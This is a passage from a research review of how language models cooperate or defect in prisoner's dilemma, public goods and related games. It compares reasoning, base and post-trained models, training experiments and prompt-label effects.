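The prisoner's dilemma had only one round, so that round was also the last. The reasoning models almost always defected, as theory predicts selfish players will. DeepSeek-V3 defected even without extended reasoning, so the lack of it doesn't always lead to cooperation.

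In another experiment, groups of four played ten rounds of the public goods game without knowing the number of rounds in advance. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. GPT-4o also contributed less as the rounds went on. By the end, it was partly responding to its partners, so the later rounds don't measure its initial willingness to contribute.

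#### Free-riding when players can reward and punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* reports a similar difference in a more complicated game. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. Players then decided how many tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions in each group by 1.6 and divided the result among its members.

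Among the ordinary models, average contributions ranged from 13.7 tokens for GPT-4o to 18.7 for Llama 3.3 70B. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini averaged 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2. The researchers counted a contribution of five tokens or less as free-riding, which o1-mini did 69% of the time and the ordinary models never did.

When the model stayed the same, however, more reasoning went with higher contributions. o3-mini contributed an average of 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The evidence is thin because the researchers ran the high-effort version only once. Free-riding also rose to 30% at that setting.

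The possibility of rewards and punishments makes these contributions hard to interpret. A selfish player may benefit from contributing if it expects the others to reward contributors or punish free-riders, so extra reasoning could raise contributions without making a model more generous. The figures are also averages over the whole game. They are weaker evidence about final-round cooperation than Li and Shirado's single-round games.

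### Newer models that reason and still cooperate

A reasoning model and an ordinary model usually differ in more than the length of their reasoning, because developers may also have changed the training data, the size of the model or the behaviour they reward. Affonso's experiment includes two closer comparisons, and neither shows much difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in its standard version and 26.5% in its thinking version. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. The standard versions could also write out some reasoning before they chose, so these comparisons are between shorter and longer reasoning. The figures cover whole games, so opposite changes in early and late rounds could cancel out.

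de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, provide the strongest recent counterexample to the idea that good reasoning ends cooperation. They had models play 20 rounds with a scripted partner whom the prompt described as a person. The models chose between a "green" and a "blue" project, with payoffs of 5 points each for mutual cooperation, 3 each for mutual defection, and 7 and 2 when only one player defected. Cooperating with a cooperator requires the same weight on the partner's points as with the usual payoffs, more than two thirds.

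The next table gives the percentage of last rounds in which each model cooperated with a partner following a generous strategy, which rewards cooperation and often forgives defection. The percentages combine all the reputations and facial expressions the researchers gave the partner.

| Developer | Earlier model | Newer reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 100 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 100 |
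| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 73 | Gemini 3 Flash: 61 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 72 | GPT-5.2: 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 of these last rounds, while GPT-5.2 defected in all 90. When the partner had a good reputation and cooperative expressions, GPT-5.2 put the likelihood that the partner would cooperate at 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1 and still defected, so it was not simply protecting itself from an expected defection.

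All the models correctly answered every question on a test of the rules. The researchers also had them play a "harmony game", where cooperating earns the player more no matter what the partner does. The earlier models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were matching an uncooperative partner. All three newer models cooperated in every round.

This makes two forms of the failed-reasoning explanation unlikely for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the model can act on a dominant action in a game of the same size and its responses to its partner's moves depend on the payoffs. It kept cooperating with partners who often defected in the harmony game, but usually retaliated in the prisoner's dilemma. It might still recognise a prisoner's dilemma and apply a familiar strategy without checking what changes in the last round. Its explanations from earlier rounds mention tit-for-tat,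 which makes no exception for round 20.

Gemini 3 Flash's choices show that past play can matter as much as the payoffs. The model almost always defected in Kundu and colleagues' single-round game, but cooperated in most last rounds with a generous partner in de Melo and colleagues' experiment. A wish to return earlier cooperation could produce this difference, while concern for the partner's points alone would not obviously do so. Differences between the two prompts might also have contributed.

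In an earlier version of the same experiment, human players cooperated with the generous partner in 52% of last rounds, far more than the 10 to 20% that Affonso cites. People may be much more willing to cooperate at the end if their partner has been generous throughout. A model that copied people could therefore cooperate too, but this would not explain why Claude always cooperated.

### Knowing the best move and playing it

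A model may cooperate because it can't work out that defection has a higher payoff, because it can work this out but is unwilling to defect, or because it can work this out but never does so while playing. In the third case, the model plays as if it couldn't do the calculation, but testing its knowledge of game theory would not reveal why.

A general inability to reason strategically could plausibly explain why many early models cooperated. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models (2024)* reports that strategic reasoning was almost absent from ordinary models until the first reasoning models appeared. This explanation is much less plausible for the strongest models now. In *GENSTRAT (2026)*, GPT-6 Astra played 27 games for which the researchers had calculated the equilibrium, and 99% of its moves were as good as any available move against an equilibrium player. Most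 other leading models scored 87% to 95% on the hardest games. Comparing two payoffs in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma should be easier than playing these games.

Models do not always use what they can work out. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, describes a case in which GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate between two options, but did not act on this. Similarly, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, could read from the internal activity of each of four open models which action the payoffs favoured, but this information did not always guide the model's choice.

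Yadav and colleagues designed an experiment to separate models' ability to cooperate from their willingness to do so. Ten copies of a model each held information that the others needed to complete tasks. The prompt told them to maximise the group's total revenue, and sharing information cost nothing. In one version, a program answered every request, so the result depended on whether the models could ask for what they needed and submit their work. In another, the program made the requests, and the models only had to answer them.

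OpenAI's o3 reached 95% of the maximum when the program answered requests, but only 15% when o3 had to answer them itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 26% in the first case and 86% in the second. A low score in the ordinary version of the task would not have shown whether a model could do the work but did not help, like o3, or helped but struggled with the work, like Gemini.

This study revealed an unwillingness to help in a setting that was not a social dilemma, whereas the question here is why models cooperate at a cost to themselves. The same approach could still work. Researchers could ask a model which choice earns it more in the last round, then have it play in a separate conversation so that the question doesn't influence its choice. If it answers correctly but cooperates, that rules out inability. To find out whether it used that knowledge, they would also need to check whether its reasoning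 during play mentioned the gain from defecting.

De Melo and colleagues come closest to this design, because they tested whether the models understood the rules and had them play a second game, the harmony game, which has a dominant action. But the test did not cover the best last move, and the harmony game does not show whether a model makes the same comparison after 19 rounds of cooperation.

### A corrected mistake or an abandoned preference

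Suppose a model cooperates in 95 of 100 games when it answers directly and in 16 when it reasons first. Two explanations predict this same fall in cooperation. The model may have been aiming for the most points all along, and corrected a mistake by reasoning. Or it may have started with a preference for fairness, then focused on its own payoff as it reasoned until that preference no longer affected its choice.

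*Corrupted by Reasoning* includes explanations from models that fit each account. Llama 3.3 wrote that contributing would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, a player gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so the claim about its own payoff is wrong unless rewards from other players make up the difference. Llama did mention such rewards, but it also treated higher group earnings as a gain for itself. If better reasoning led it to contribute less, it could be correcting a mistake.

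In contrast, o1-mini correctly noted that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, although the prompt had not told it to pursue that goal. Arithmetic can show that free-riding earns a player more, but not that the player should care only about its own earnings. Training on mathematics problems might encourage a model to treat a payoff table as an exercise with one correct answer, and to assume that this is the choice that earns it the most.

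Li and Shirado's dictator game helps to separate the two accounts. The player has no partner's move to predict, and keeping everything obviously leaves the player with the most money. Yet all three reasoning models gave away less than the ordinary models did. Correcting a strategic mistake can't easily explain this, so the reasoning models seem to have become less generous as well as better at calculating.

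The size of the decline varies between games, however. In a game where giving was plainly a gift, the average share o1 gave was only 8 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's, while its cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma was 79 points lower. o1 may have defected in the prisoner's dilemma because it identified defection as the dominant strategy, or because it was willing to share but predicted that its partner would defect.

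A more direct test would change the content of the reasoning but keep its length the same. Researchers could tell a model that answers immediately that defecting earns it 2 more points if the partner cooperates and 1 more if the partner defects. If the model had cooperated because it didn't know this, it should now defect. A second version could add how each choice would affect the partner's score. If that restored cooperation, the model would be responding to the partner's interests, and miscalculation of its own payoff alone couldn't explain the result.

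## Comparing models before and after post-training

If post-training gives models a prosocial disposition, an assistant should cooperate more than the base model it came from. In *CoopShift*, Liu and colleagues compared the base and SFT models in seven open families with versions trained further on preferences or rewards. On average, the base models cooperated most. But much of this difference comes from three base models that cooperated in almost every round of almost every game, so the result is weaker evidence against a trained disposition than it first appears.

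### Seven families in seven games

The base models are OLMo 3, SmolLM2, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The post-trained versions of the last three are called Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Nemotron-Cascade. All the models have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants. The last step of post-training was direct training on pairs of better and worse answers for four models, RLHF for two, and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems for DeepSeekMath.

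Copies of one model played each other for 200 rounds, seeing either the previous two rounds or the previous forty. They wrote a short rationale before each choice. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round, so this part of the experiment had no known last round.

In three of the games, a player always earns more in the current round by not cooperating. One is a public goods game in which three or five players each keep a point or put it in a pot, and every point in the pot returns between 0.4 and 0.8 points to each player. In another, three players draw on a common resource, and a player always earns more by taking a lot than by holding back. The last is a three-player donation version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player starts with 2 points and can give up some of them so that each of the others receives points. If a donor gives up 0.6 points and each of the others receives 0.6, everyone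 ends with 2.6 points when all donate and 2 when nobody does. A player who keeps everything while the others donate ends with 3.2.

Two other games give selfish players a reason to cooperate even in a single round. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, so a player does better by volunteering if nobody else will. In the assurance game, which is a stag hunt, a player does better by joining a project if enough others join too.

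The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices with forty rounds visible, averaged over the seven families and all the payoffs tested.

| Game | Base | SFT | Reward-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| Common resource | 65 | 31 | 23 |
| Donation prisoner's dilemma | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Assurance | 87 | 76 | 78 |

The largest relative fall was in the donation game, where the reward-trained versions cooperated between 9% and 12% of the time, depending on the payoffs. Post-trained versions also cooperated less in a trust game, the only other game with two choices. They cooperated more than the base models only in the traveler's dilemma, where two players each claim an amount and the lower claimant receives a bonus. High claims are the cooperative choice, and the post-trained versions made higher claims.

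The post-trained models cooperated less than the base models, and in the public goods and donation games they also earned fewer points on average. These results are therefore not evidence that post-training teaches models to pursue their own long-run interest.

At face value, the averages fit the prediction by Downes and colleagues that base models cooperate more than their post-trained versions. They also fit Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's finding that a base Llama model showed a stronger tendency to cooperate in its internal activity than its instruction-tuned version did. The results for individual model families are much less consistent.

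### What the base models' average hides

The next table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in two of the games for each family, again with forty rounds visible.

| Family | Donation, base | Donation, reward-trained | Public goods, base | Public goods, reward-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 36 |
| DeepSeekMath | 96 | 4 | 99 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | 89 | 6 | 98 | 30 |
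| Mistral / Zephyr | 48 | 15 | 48 | 89 |
| InternLM2 | 42 | 35 | 37 | 46 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 13 |
| Qwen3 / Nemotron-Cascade | 1 | 3 | 16 | 41 |

In the donation game, Mistral is the only base model within a few points of the 54% average, and the others range from almost never donating to always donating. In the public goods game, the overall fall in contributions comes entirely from the three highest-contributing families. In the other four, post-training raised average contributions from about 28% to 47%. The increase in the Qwen3 family matches Teo's finding that instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models start with higher contributions than their base versions.

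There is good reason to doubt that the three most cooperative base models cooperated out of goodwill. SmolLM2's base model cooperated in more than 99% of its choices in all five games in the first table, but in the traveler's dilemma it claimed close to the minimum, the least cooperative choice. A bias towards one position in the list of options could explain both results, if the prompts listed cooperation and the lowest claim in that position.

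Other base models cooperated at middling rates that hardly changed with the payoffs. InternLM2's base model volunteered about 36% of the time whether a volunteer gave up an eighth of the benefit or seven eighths of it. In the donation game, the average donation rate for all the base models was 54.3% both when a donation gave the others 2.4 times what the donor gave up and when it gave them only 1.1 times. A player who donates out of concern for others needs to value their points at more than 0.42 of its own in the first case and more than 0.91 in the second, so some of these players should stop donating as the benefit shrinks.

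The base models of OLMo 3 and Nemotron-Cascade distinguished between games. They donated in 2% of choices or fewer, but joined the assurance project, where joining can benefit a selfish player, at least 96% of the time on average. OLMo 3's base model also volunteered less as the cost rose, from 83% down to 30%. These two base models responded most sensibly to the differences between games, and they were also the two that almost never donated, which is some evidence against the view that pretraining on human text leaves models with a general habit of cooperating.

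Given a game prompt, a base model predicts how such a document might continue, so its answer may not be a choice in the ordinary sense. If the prompt contains forty rounds of identical moves, one more is a natural continuation. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) points out that pretrained models, unlike instruction-tuned ones, are not "agent models", because they learn from billions of snippets of text whose context is hidden.

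Base models can still be informative about people. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted more than 10,000 human decisions. In games with several rounds, the base model predicted people better in nearly ten comparisons for every one it lost. Post-trained models did better in one-shot textbook games and in the first round of longer games, an exception to the advantage for base models that Binz and colleagues reported. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models towards the solutions of game theory and away from the reciprocity and retaliation that develop between people over several rounds. However, their models were predicting people, often from a record of human play, while the base models in *CoopShift* were continuing records produced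 by copies of themselves.

The cooperation rates in *CoopShift* also depend on how the researchers ran the games. Gao and Raffo tested five models of similar size, most of them instruction-tuned, and several cooperated more than 80% of the time when their partners kept changing. Comparing training stages is more informative than looking at any single rate, because the models from all three stages in a family played with the same rules and prompts.

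### How a longer history lowers cooperation

The post-trained models cooperated more than the first table suggests when only two earlier rounds were visible. Across the six games with two choices, extending the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 for SFT models and 11 for reward-trained models. *The Memory Curse*, an earlier paper by Liu and colleagues, had described this effect.

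Most of the extra decline was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Reward training added about 3 points on average, but the families varied enough that this could be due to chance. Cooperation fell at both post-trained stages in all seven families, and in six it fell more than in the base model. The exception was InternLM2, whose base model lost 7.6 points while its post-trained versions lost less than 3.

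Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop as a possible cause. One copy defects, its partner stops cooperating in response, and the first copy then has an uncooperative partner to respond to. With a longer record, such episodes may stay visible for more rounds. A base model that always cooperates never starts the loop. The low rates after post-training could therefore come from models that would otherwise cooperate but are slow to resume after a defection.

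The one-shot results give this some support. In a single public goods decision with no history, reward-trained models contributed about 9 percentage points more often than SFT models, but in repeated play they contributed about 1 point less often. In the volunteer's dilemma, the average difference also reversed, from 3 points more to 7 points less, and it moved in that direction in all seven families. Reward training can make a model more cooperative in a single decision but less cooperative after 200 rounds with its own copy.

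### When the prompt announces the last round

None of this tests final-round cooperation, because the models expected the game to continue. Liu and colleagues tested it separately by asking for one choice after a scripted record of past play and varying only the instructions about the future. The round number was 41 in both versions. The continuing prompt included a 99% chance of another round, a long-run goal, and a statement that actions would be visible in future rounds.

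The records covered seven patterns, including constant cooperation, constant defection and a switch from one to the other after 20 rounds. Some prompts contained no record. The table gives results for the three games in which not cooperating is the dominant action in the last round. The first two columns show the percentage of cooperative choices, averaged over all three training stages. The other columns show how many percentage points the continuing prompt added at each stage.

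| Game | Last round | Likely to continue | Base | SFT | Reward-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 73.7 | 73.2 | −0.1 | +2.5 | −3.9 |
| Common resource | 43.9 | 59.0 | +6.2 | +14.0 | +25.1 |
| Donation prisoner's dilemma | 61.0 | 64.0 | −0.8 | +5.5 | +4.4 |

A self-interested player would never cooperate in the last round of these games, but the models often did. In two of the three games, the announcement made little difference on average, partly because the base models' public goods contributions and donations hardly changed. A model that ignores most of the prompt would produce the same result as one that is committed to cooperating.

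The post-trained models must have produced a substantial share of the last-round cooperation. Even if every base model had contributed every time in the public goods game, models from the other two stages would have had to contribute in at least 60% of last rounds for the average to reach 73.7%. The same calculation for the donation game gives at least 41%, compared with 14% and 10% in self-play. Cooperative records in the prompts may explain part of that gap. The models also had to answer without writing a rationale, and in *The Memory Curse* cooperation often held up better without written reasoning.

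Post-training can also make a model more responsive to whether the game is ending. In the common resource game, the prompt saying play would probably continue raised restraint by 6 points in base models and by 25 in reward-trained ones. Better strategic reasoning would produce this result, but the same models contributed slightly more in the last round of the public goods game than when play would probably continue. Even more surprisingly, the prospect of future rounds lowered claims in the traveler's dilemma by about 13 points on the 100-point scale. The two prompts differ in several ways, including the stated goal, so it isn't clear which difference the models responded to.

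#### Last-round contributions with real records

A further public goods test used records from actual games, and the small post-trained models wrote a rationale before choosing whether to contribute a point or keep it. Keeping the point always earned them more. Even so, when the prompt announced the last round, SFT models contributed 36% of the time and reward-trained models 35%. When play was likely to continue, the figures were 42% and 41%.

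Hiding the records of past moves raised last-round contributions to about 52% for SFT models and 47% for reward-trained ones. Past moves can't change how many points a player gives up by contributing in the last round, so a player who cared only about its own points would ignore them. A conditional cooperator would respond to them, and so would a model that continues whatever pattern is in its input. These results varied widely between model families, especially among the reward-trained models, so the averages do not describe how any one family would behave.

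### Seven stages of one model

Three stages per family are too few to show which kind of training changes cooperation, but Liu and colleagues could test seven stages of Nemotron-Cascade. Its developers used supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, then rewarded the model for following explicit instructions about its answers, and then for solving mathematics problems, writing working code and repairing software. The table shows average cooperation across the same five games as the first table, with slightly different payoffs.

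| Latest training | One-shot decision | 200 rounds, forty visible |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55 | 46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40 | 45 |
| RLHF | 56 | 39 |
| Instruction following | 67 | 53 |
| Mathematics | 66 | 54 |
| Code | 61 | 53 |
| Software repair | 62 | 52 |

RLHF raised cooperation by 16 points in one-shot decisions and lowered it by 7 points in repeated play. Testing only one of these formats would have given a misleading result about how RLHF affects cooperation.

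Cooperation in repeated play rose most during the instruction-following stage, although that stage rewarded the model for following constraints on its answers, not for generosity. Cooperation also became less sensitive to the payoffs at this stage, which is evidence against the model having simply become better at weighing costs and benefits. These results are averages over five games, two of which can reward a selfish player for cooperating, so the model may not have become more willing to make sacrifices.

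Training on mathematics barely changed Nemotron-Cascade's cooperation, but DeepSeekMath's public goods contributions fell from 36% to 4% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Mathematics training may teach models to treat a payoff table as an exercise with a selfish solution, but it does not do so reliably. The rest of the two models' training differed too much for this comparison to show why the effects differed.

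### Training models to cooperate or defect

Other researchers have trained a model towards a chosen goal, which gives much clearer evidence of cause and effect. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with Gemma 2 2B, a small instruction-tuned model. The model played a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, except that exploiting a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 5. In the prompt, the researchers showed each player's previous move, labelled the choices "action1" and "action2", and asked for the action that would achieve the highest score.

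The researchers then used reinforcement learning with different rewards:

| Reward for each move | What the model learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| Its own points | To defect |
| Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| A penalty of 3 for defecting after the partner cooperated | Almost never to defect against a cooperator |

The first result is poor long-run play against tit-for-tat, where steady cooperation earns 3 points a round and steady defection soon earns only 1. The reward for each move was that round's points, so the model got no credit for keeping its partner cooperative. The reward based on both players' points makes cooperation the dominant action, because cooperating raises the combined total by 2 whatever the partner does.

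Tennant and colleagues also trained a model to defect, then switched to one of the moral rewards halfway through. The model partly unlearned its selfish play during training, and in later tests it played much like models trained only on moral rewards. The models' learned behavior carried over to four other games with new action labels. For instance, those trained with the penalty still almost never defected against a cooperator.

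However, the models learned something narrower than a moral principle. Swapping the meanings of "action1" and "action2" changed their behaviour, which suggests that training had tied the habit partly to the labels. The model trained on combined points also kept cooperating in a game where defecting would sometimes have earned the players more in total, so it had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total.

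#### Four hundred examples for GPT-4o

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised fine-tuning to train a much larger model, GPT-4o. They calculated the best choices in prisoner's dilemmas with many different payoffs using two utility functions, which assign a value to each outcome. One function counted only the player's own points. The other gave half its weight to those points and half to what the player would earn if the partner followed the same strategy, a version of Kant's test of whether everyone could act the same way. Each model learned from 400 worked examples that included the reasoning and the answer.

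The test games were sequential, so the second player knew the first player's choice and moved last. This is very close to the last round of a repeated game, except that the player doesn't have to guess what the partner will do. The table shows how often the second player cooperated, averaged over six sets of payoffs.

| Player | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 6% |
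| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o trained on the selfish function | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o trained on the moral function | 89% | 6% |

Lu and colleagues eliminated GPT-4o's last-move cooperation by training it on only 400 examples. When they instead described a self-interested player in the prompt, the model still cooperated at high rates.

The model trained on the moral function also responded to the payoffs in a way that ordinary GPT-4o did not. In one game, mutual cooperation gave each player 45 points, while exploiting a cooperator gave 90 and being exploited gave 10. A player equally likely to exploit or be exploited would average 50 points, more than from mutual cooperation. The moral function therefore supports cooperation less in this game, and the trained model returned cooperation only 32% of the time, compared with 90% for ordinary GPT-4o. In the other five games, mutual cooperation gave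 more points than the average of exploiting and being exploited, and the trained model always returned cooperation.

The selfish training had less consistent results. The model always cooperated when it moved first, even though its stated estimate was that the partner would return cooperation only about half the time. At that rate, with the payoffs above, cooperating first would earn about 28 points on average and defecting first about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many examples in which cooperating first was the best choice. The model seems to have learned that pattern as well as the selfish goal.

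These experiments show that training can teach a model to cooperate on the last move or to stop cooperating there. They do not show that ordinary post-training has either effect, because the researchers chose rewards and examples that directly favoured particular moves and started from assistants that had already been through post-training.

### Changes between generations of commercial models

The models with the most striking final-round behaviour are commercial. Affonso found that cooperation fell in newer OpenAI models and rose in newer Google models, and both trends also hold within single product lines. Over a whole game, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5% and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%. In the smaller Nano models, the rate fell from 15.1% in GPT-4.1 to 1.5% in GPT-5. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3.

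Affonso describes a continuous 33-fold decline in cooperation from OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, but both generation and size change across that sequence. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, the decline is eightfold, which is still very large. A company making that upgrade would see the defection rate nearly double, from about 50% to 94%, although Affonso warns that the new model would defect 33 times more often.

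Some of the other comparisons are between models that faced different partners. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% of the time, while Anthropic's larger Sonnet and Opus models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training produces more cooperation in more capable models. But the larger models faced only fixed strategies, while Haiku also played against other language models, including some that nearly always defected. A conditional cooperator with the same disposition as the larger models would cooperate less in Haiku's position. Different partners can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

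Changes in overall cooperation also don't show whether a model cooperates in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, cooperated much more than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it never cooperated in a known last round.

### Why company comparisons don't identify the cause

In Affonso's data, a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, its generation or whether it is a reasoning model. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's "constitutional AI", which uses a written set of principles to judge answers, may produce more consistent behaviour than other companies' RLHF, but notes that observational data can't identify the causal mechanism.

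Comparing companies does not isolate the effect of any one training decision. Anthropic and OpenAI may choose different text for pretraining, write different example answers, reward different behaviour and train on different amounts of mathematics or code. Several of these choices could affect cooperation, and a company can change more than one of them between generations. The published rates are consistent with at least three explanations for the decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models: more training on problems with a single correct answer, less reward for agreeable replies, or a different way of building small models.

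Models from the same company can also differ as much as models from different companies, as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 did in the prisoner's dilemma run by Li and Shirado.

To isolate a training step, researchers need versions of a model that differ only in that step. They could train several copies of the same SFT model, rewarding one for considerate answers and another for correct mathematics, and then have each play ten-round games with an announced end. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are best placed to do this for their own models that Affonso tested, since they have not released the intermediate versions. Comparing Claude Opus 4.6's base model with the finished assistant would be simpler and would still show whether the last-round cooperation existed before post-training.

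## Changing the labels and reading the activations

A player that cooperates out of concern for its partner should do so whatever the two options are called. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested this by renaming the options for four open models, and then examined the models' internal activity. They conclude that the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" trigger the cooperation. Their label experiments support this fairly well for the three larger models, but the evidence from the models' internal activity is weaker, and some newer models cooperate without seeing those words.

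### Fifty rounds with the usual labels

Two copies of a model played each other for 50 rounds with the usual payoffs. The prompt named the game, told each copy to maximise its own total payoff, and stated that the Nash equilibrium was for both to defect, although both would do better by cooperating. In one version the model had to answer with a single word, in another it had to reason step by step first, and in a third it could reason privately but did not have to.

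Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured how far play was from equilibrium on a scale from 0, when both players always defect, to 2, when both always cooperate. Halving their figures gives approximate cooperation rates, which the table shows as percentages.

| Model | Single word | Step-by-step reasoning | Optional private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Llama-3-70B | 100 | 0 | 47 |
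| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 22 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 15 | 67 |

When answering with a single word, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every run, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected. Step-by-step reasoning changed Llama-3-70B from always cooperating to almost always defecting. When reasoning this way, Qwen2.5-32B varied so much between runs that its average does not represent individual runs well.

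This drop is consistent with both failed reasoning and imitation, as is the similar drop that Li and Shirado found in GPT-4o. But the prompt stated the equilibrium, so a model that reasoned step by step may have just repeated it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that removing the statement made little difference to single-word answers, but they don't report the same check for step-by-step reasoning.

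The prompt gave the current round number but not the total, referring only to "many rounds". Without a known last round, constant cooperation isn't necessarily a mistake, so the paper goes too far in calling it a complete failure to play Nash. The experiment can show what triggers a model's cooperation, but not whether the model would keep cooperating in a round it knew was the last.

### Circle and Square

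Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the prompt one step at a time, always asking for a one-word answer. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

| Change to the prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No statement of the equilibrium | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| No name for the game either | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
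| Each payoff doubled, plus 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| "Circle" and "Square" as labels | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The larger models cooperated almost every time with the original labels, but only about half the time after the labels changed. Random choice would produce roughly the same rate, so the models seem to have relied on the original labels and not calculated a choice from the payoffs once those labels were gone. Llama-3-8B's defection also depended on the wording. It stopped defecting when the prompt no longer called the game a prisoner's dilemma, although the payoffs were the same.

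These percentages depend partly on how the researchers drew the answers, which involved some randomness. When they always took the most likely answer instead, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round even with "Circle" and "Square", Llama-3-70B cooperated in 74% of rounds, and Qwen2.5-32B fell to 8%.

A player who valued each of its partner's points at more than two thirds of one of its own would cooperate in all five versions, because the new labels and payoffs don't change that threshold. So the larger models' cooperation can't come from placing a constant value on the partner's points.

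A preference for mutual cooperation is harder to rule out, because the word "Cooperate", unlike "Circle", suggests to both players which outcome to aim for. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) mentions an experiment in which people also chose differently depending on whether the game was presented as a Wall Street venture or a community effort. Still, two players who wanted mutual cooperation had 50 rounds to reach it, and these models mostly didn't.

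#### Six random dilemmas

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 games with random payoffs and the labels "Circle" and "Square". Six had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, and in these the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. Llama-3-8B cooperated 95% of the time in one of the six and almost never in four others.

The payoffs changed along with the labels, so some of the drop could be a sensible response to dilemmas where cooperating takes a bigger sacrifice, but that can't explain all of it. In one of the six dilemmas, mutual cooperation gives each player 7 points. By cooperating, the first player gives up 2 points and the partner gains 7, whatever the partner does. The second player gives up 1 and the partner gains 4. Cooperation therefore requires the first player to value the partner's points at only 2/7 of their own, and the second player at only 1/4,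 compared with 2/3 in the standard game. Models that cared enough about their partners to cooperate constantly in the standard game should have cooperated constantly here too, but the reported distances from equilibrium imply that no model cooperated in more than about 31% of its choices, counting both players.

The random games also undermine the paper's claim that these models fail to play the equilibrium because of their response to words "rather than missing competence". Without the words, Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the 48 games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. In a quarter of the games, the only equilibrium required players to randomise, which is difficult for a language model. But Llama-3-70B also failed in games where both players had a dominant action, so poor reasoning remains part of the explanation for at least that model.

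### Wording, order and layout in other experiments

Other researchers have found that models tend to defect when they are given only the payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models 490 prisoner's dilemmas with no story, and on average they chose defection, the equilibrium action, 91% of the time. When the paper added explicit payoffs to realistic stories, equilibrium choices in the prisoner's dilemma and a related game rose by 7.7 percentage points across 14 models.

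The story around a game can have a much larger effect. Lorè and Heydari combined four games with five settings, such as a summit between heads of state, a meeting of chief executives and a chat between friends. They ran each combination 300 times. GPT-4 mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma, but when the players were friends it always cooperated, in all four games. Its stated reason was the value of a long-term relationship, although nothing in the description of the game supported that. GPT-3.5 responded more to the setting than to the payoffs.

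In Kundu and colleagues' games between similar players, Gemma almost stopped cooperating when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. Gemini and GPT hardly changed their behavior.

#### The same instructions as a sentence or a list

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested four newer models in a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and an announced length of ten rounds. In one comparison, they replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with moral language about cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person. This raised cooperation between two copies of GPT-5.2 by 19 percentage points. Cooperation changed by about 2 points or less for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and the effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash was not statistically significant.

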